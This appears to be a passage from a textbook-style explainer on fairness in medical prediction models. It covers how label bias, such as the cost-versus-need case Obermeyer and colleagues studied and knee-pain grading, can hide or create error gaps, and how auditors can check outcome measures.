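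Adding patients from a group helps when the training data include too few of them for the model to learn how the inputs relate to severity in that group. Fitting 20 coefficients to 100 patients from group B would add about 20 to the model's average squared error, on top of the unavoidable 90. With 1,000 patients, it would add about 2. Giving existing patients more weight is not a substitute for adding new ones. If 200 of 1,000 patients are in group B and each counts four times as much as a patient in group A, the fit is about as precise as one based on 640 equally weighted patients. A small group may also meet a cap in the training data but exceed it among new patients. Agarwal and colleagues allow a margin of error for this, which at best halves when the number of patients in the group quadruples.

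If the marker itself is too noisy, a better test will help, but more patients will not. Raising the share of variance the marker explains from 60% to 90% would cut the unavoidable loss from 90 to 22.5 in both groups.

A developer can find out which remedy is needed by refitting the model without half of group B's patients. If group B's loss rises sharply, recruiting more patients from that group should lower it. If the loss barely changes, the money is better spent on a more informative measurement or, where the loss comes from giving both groups the same prediction, on a model that can treat them differently.

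## What if the recorded outcome is itself biased?

Signed error, calibration, net benefit and the training methods meant to close an error gap all compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records are less accurate for one group, a model can do well on all of these comparisons and still predict that group's actual outcomes poorly. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this problem label bias. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it is biased if it differs systematically from the outcome that matters.

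A recorded outcome may measure the wrong quantity, such as spending instead of illness, or measure the right one inaccurately. Chen, Pierson and colleagues give an example of inaccurate measurement in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2021): acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Women can have different symptoms from men and get care later, which can skew the diagnoses in their notes.

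### A perfect result against the wrong records

As in the earlier example with missing tests, suppose groups A and B are equally ill but only group B's records are too low, this time by 5 points. True severity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. A model that reproduces the records exactly gives these results for group B:

| Group B | Judged by the records | Judged by true severity |
|---|---|---|
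| Mean signed error | 0 | −5 |
| Average severity at a prediction of 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Ill patients missed at a threshold of 50 | 0% | 26% |
| Share of the possible net benefit achieved | 100% | 74% |

The middle column is identical to group A's results, so an audit would find no gap even though the clinic left a quarter of group B's ill patients untreated.

The same audit would penalise a correct model. A model that predicted everyone's true severity would appear to overestimate group B by 5 points, and a developer who added a penalty for this gap would train it to under-diagnose group B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports this kind of failure in a simulation with biased outcomes. Enforcing any fairness constraint other than statistical parity failed in that simulation because the others all depend on the biased outcome.

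Recruiting more patients from group B doesn't help either, because the model would learn the same error from their records, only more precisely. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias affected the equal opportunity gap considerably more than under-representation did.

The result changes if the model cannot distinguish the groups. With equal numbers in each group, its predictions would be 2.5 points too low for everybody. They would look 2.5 points too low in group A and 2.5 too high in group B when compared with the records, so the audit would show a 5-point gap where none exists. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a test of this with medical images, in which 25% of one group's ill patients were relabelled as healthy. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier had trouble identifying the group from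 the images (an AUROC below 0.9). The easier the group was to identify, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled patients.

A measured gap can even shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in pictures. When the researchers raised label corruption in a set of face photographs from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

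### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known medical case involves a regression model whose outcome was medical spending. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses, and they use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using 2013 to 2015 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

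The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medication and costs. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration against cost, which the algorithm predicts, and against health, which the programme is meant to improve:

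| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was nearly calibrated for cost, but at the programme's cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on other research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these differences imply 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively.

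The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and mistrust of the health system. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost has to be lower for a Black patient than for an equally ill White patient.

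To show what this meant for the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted figure measures the size of the disparity, but it is not a forecast of what a better model would do, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have. Three new models, trained in the same way on different targets, give a more realistic estimate. The table describes the patients whom each model puts in the top 3%:

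| What the model predicts | Black share of those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. The selected group then accounts for less of the spending but more of the illness.

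The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

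The health measures can also be biased, because they count a chronic condition only after someone diagnoses it. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so the count may understate their illness. If so, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

### Would a parity check have caught it?

The usual argument for statistical parity when the records are suspect is that it does not use recorded outcomes. In this case, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically selected. By a rough calculation, the cut-off selected 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. An auditor relying on parity would wrongly conclude that the algorithm favoured Black patients, and enforcing parity would have cut the number of Black patients selected by a third.

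The severity score shows why. In each row below, group A's true severity averages 50, its records are right, and the model reproduces the records of both groups:

| Group B's average true severity | Error in group B's records | Average prediction, B minus A | True signed error in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 45 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 55 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 60 | −5 | +5 | −5 |

As before, parity cannot distinguish the top two rows. In the third row, a real difference in illness and an error in the records cancel out, so the model satisfies parity. In the bottom row, as with the cost algorithm, the disadvantaged group is so much sicker that it still gets higher predictions.

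*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) used 14 standard datasets to compare how much common fairness measures can change when the data are biased. Statistical parity was the most robust, and measures of whether positive predictions are equally reliable across groups were the most fragile. This is a good reason to report parity alongside measures of error, but parity ignores the recorded outcome, so it can't show whether that outcome is wrong.

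### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

A biased outcome can also come from an expert's assessment. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from research on white British populations in the 1950s. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This may be because factors outside the knee, such as stress, make their pain worse, or because the grade misses physical damage.

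Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by training a neural network to predict the pain that patients themselves reported. They used X-rays from 2,877 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it, and tested the model on another 1,295. Pain was scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the others on average. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, but among patients with the same predicted pain it was 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the model for 43%:

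| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the grade | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The grade explained 3% to 16% of the racial gap in pain (95% interval), far below the model's 33% to 56%. The model also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it wasn't just detecting race from the X-ray. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large, diverse training sets.

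This is strong evidence that the grade leaves out something visible in the knee, but weaker evidence about treatment. If a rule for considering knee surgery used the model instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualify would rise from 11% to 22%, but nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features of the knee it uses.

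Suppose a developer had trained a model to reproduce the radiologists' grades and then checked whether its errors differed by race. A model that matched every grade would have passed this check, even though it would have overlooked the same damage as the radiologists.

### Why the target mattered more than the fairness measure

Neither study's improvement came from a new fairness measure or constraint. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration and reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they compared the scores with cost or with health. The gap in average error for cost was already small, so penalizing it would have corrected little. They conclude that the remedy is to change the labels, which doesn't require new statistical techniques for fitting the model.

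Cost is still the right target for some purposes. The payment formulas that Zink and Rose studied compensate insurers for what they spend, so errors in predicted spending are what matter. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend using a different outcome when the aim is to meet health needs, and adding a fairness term to the training objective when the aim is to predict cost. The choice depends on what the prediction is for, so it can't be left to an audit of the finished model.

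If a developer has no better target, changing the inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic facts, and the other had only the 128 that describe current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

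More information made the predictions worse because past spending predicts future spending even among equally ill patients, partly because they differ in access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, that input is related to the recorded outcome but is either unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. A developer who has only the recorded outcome can check how the input relates to that outcome but has to make an assumption about how it relates to the true one.

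### Checking the outcome measure

The most practical check is to compare the groups on a second outcome measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Among patients with the same predicted severity, a blood marker or later hospital admissions should be similar in both groups. In the example with faulty records, an unbiased marker would average 55 in group A and 60 in group B among patients with a prediction of 55. But two measures can share a bias, as cost and diagnosed conditions do when both depend on seeing a doctor. If the two measures give different results, someone still has to decide which is closer to the truth.

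A **reference-standard subsample** can show whether the average error in the records differs between groups. The clinic measures the true value in a random sample from each group and compares it with the records. Kidney researchers do this by measuring GFR directly, and oximeter tests do it with blood samples. Suppose the errors in individual records have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 patients per group, the clinic can estimate the difference between the groups' average errors to within 2.8 points, which is enough to detect a bias of 5 points. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 770 patients per group. The sample has to be random because patients whom doctors choose for a thorough test are not typical. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that even a sample too small for training a model can help a developer choose its inputs.

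Pain and disability have no reference standard, since the patient's own answers are the measurement. Researchers can still test whether a questionnaire works the same way across groups by checking whether people in both groups with the same total score answer each question similarly. If one group scores lower on a question about lifting than the other group does at the same total score, that question may mean something different to them.

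This method only finds questions whose answers are inconsistent with the rest. Each of the ten questions in the Oswestry Disability Index is worth 0 to 5 points, and the total is doubled. If one group's answers were a quarter of a point too low on every question, its scores would be 5 points too low and no question would stand out. Finding a difference in how groups use the whole scale requires comparing their scores with something outside the questionnaire, such as a walking test.

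When none of these checks is possible, a **sensitivity analysis** shows how large the label error would have to be to change the conclusion. For the mean signed error gap, the calculation is simple:

true gap = measured gap + (record error in group B − record error in group A)

Record error is the average recorded value minus the average true value. If errors in the back surgery data are predictions minus actual scores, the error gap for narrowed canals was −4.6 points for non-native speakers compared with native speakers. This gap would disappear if non-native speakers' answers overstated their disability by 4.6 points relative to native speakers', which is less than a quarter of a point per question. If their answers instead understated it by 2 points relative to native speakers', the true gap would be −6.6. The evidence that these forecasts are too optimistic therefore depends on the questionnaire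 working almost equally well in both groups.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, give a similar rule for yes-or-no outcomes. If 30% of group A and 20% of group B have a recorded diagnosis, the ratio is 1.5. For the illness to be equally common in both groups, a diagnosis would have to be recorded at least 1.5 times as often in group A as in group B, either among people who have the illness or among people who don't. An auditor who finds a parity gap can use this ratio to judge whether faulty records could plausibly explain all of it.

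Such analyses often give discouraging results. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined tools that predict reoffending but are trained on arrest data, and found that even small biases in that data could call a fairness conclusion into question. Fawkes and colleagues found that realistic data problems can leave the possible range of a fairness measure so wide that the measure is useless. To narrow the range, an auditor needs evidence about how wrong the records could be, which usually means remeasuring at least some patients.
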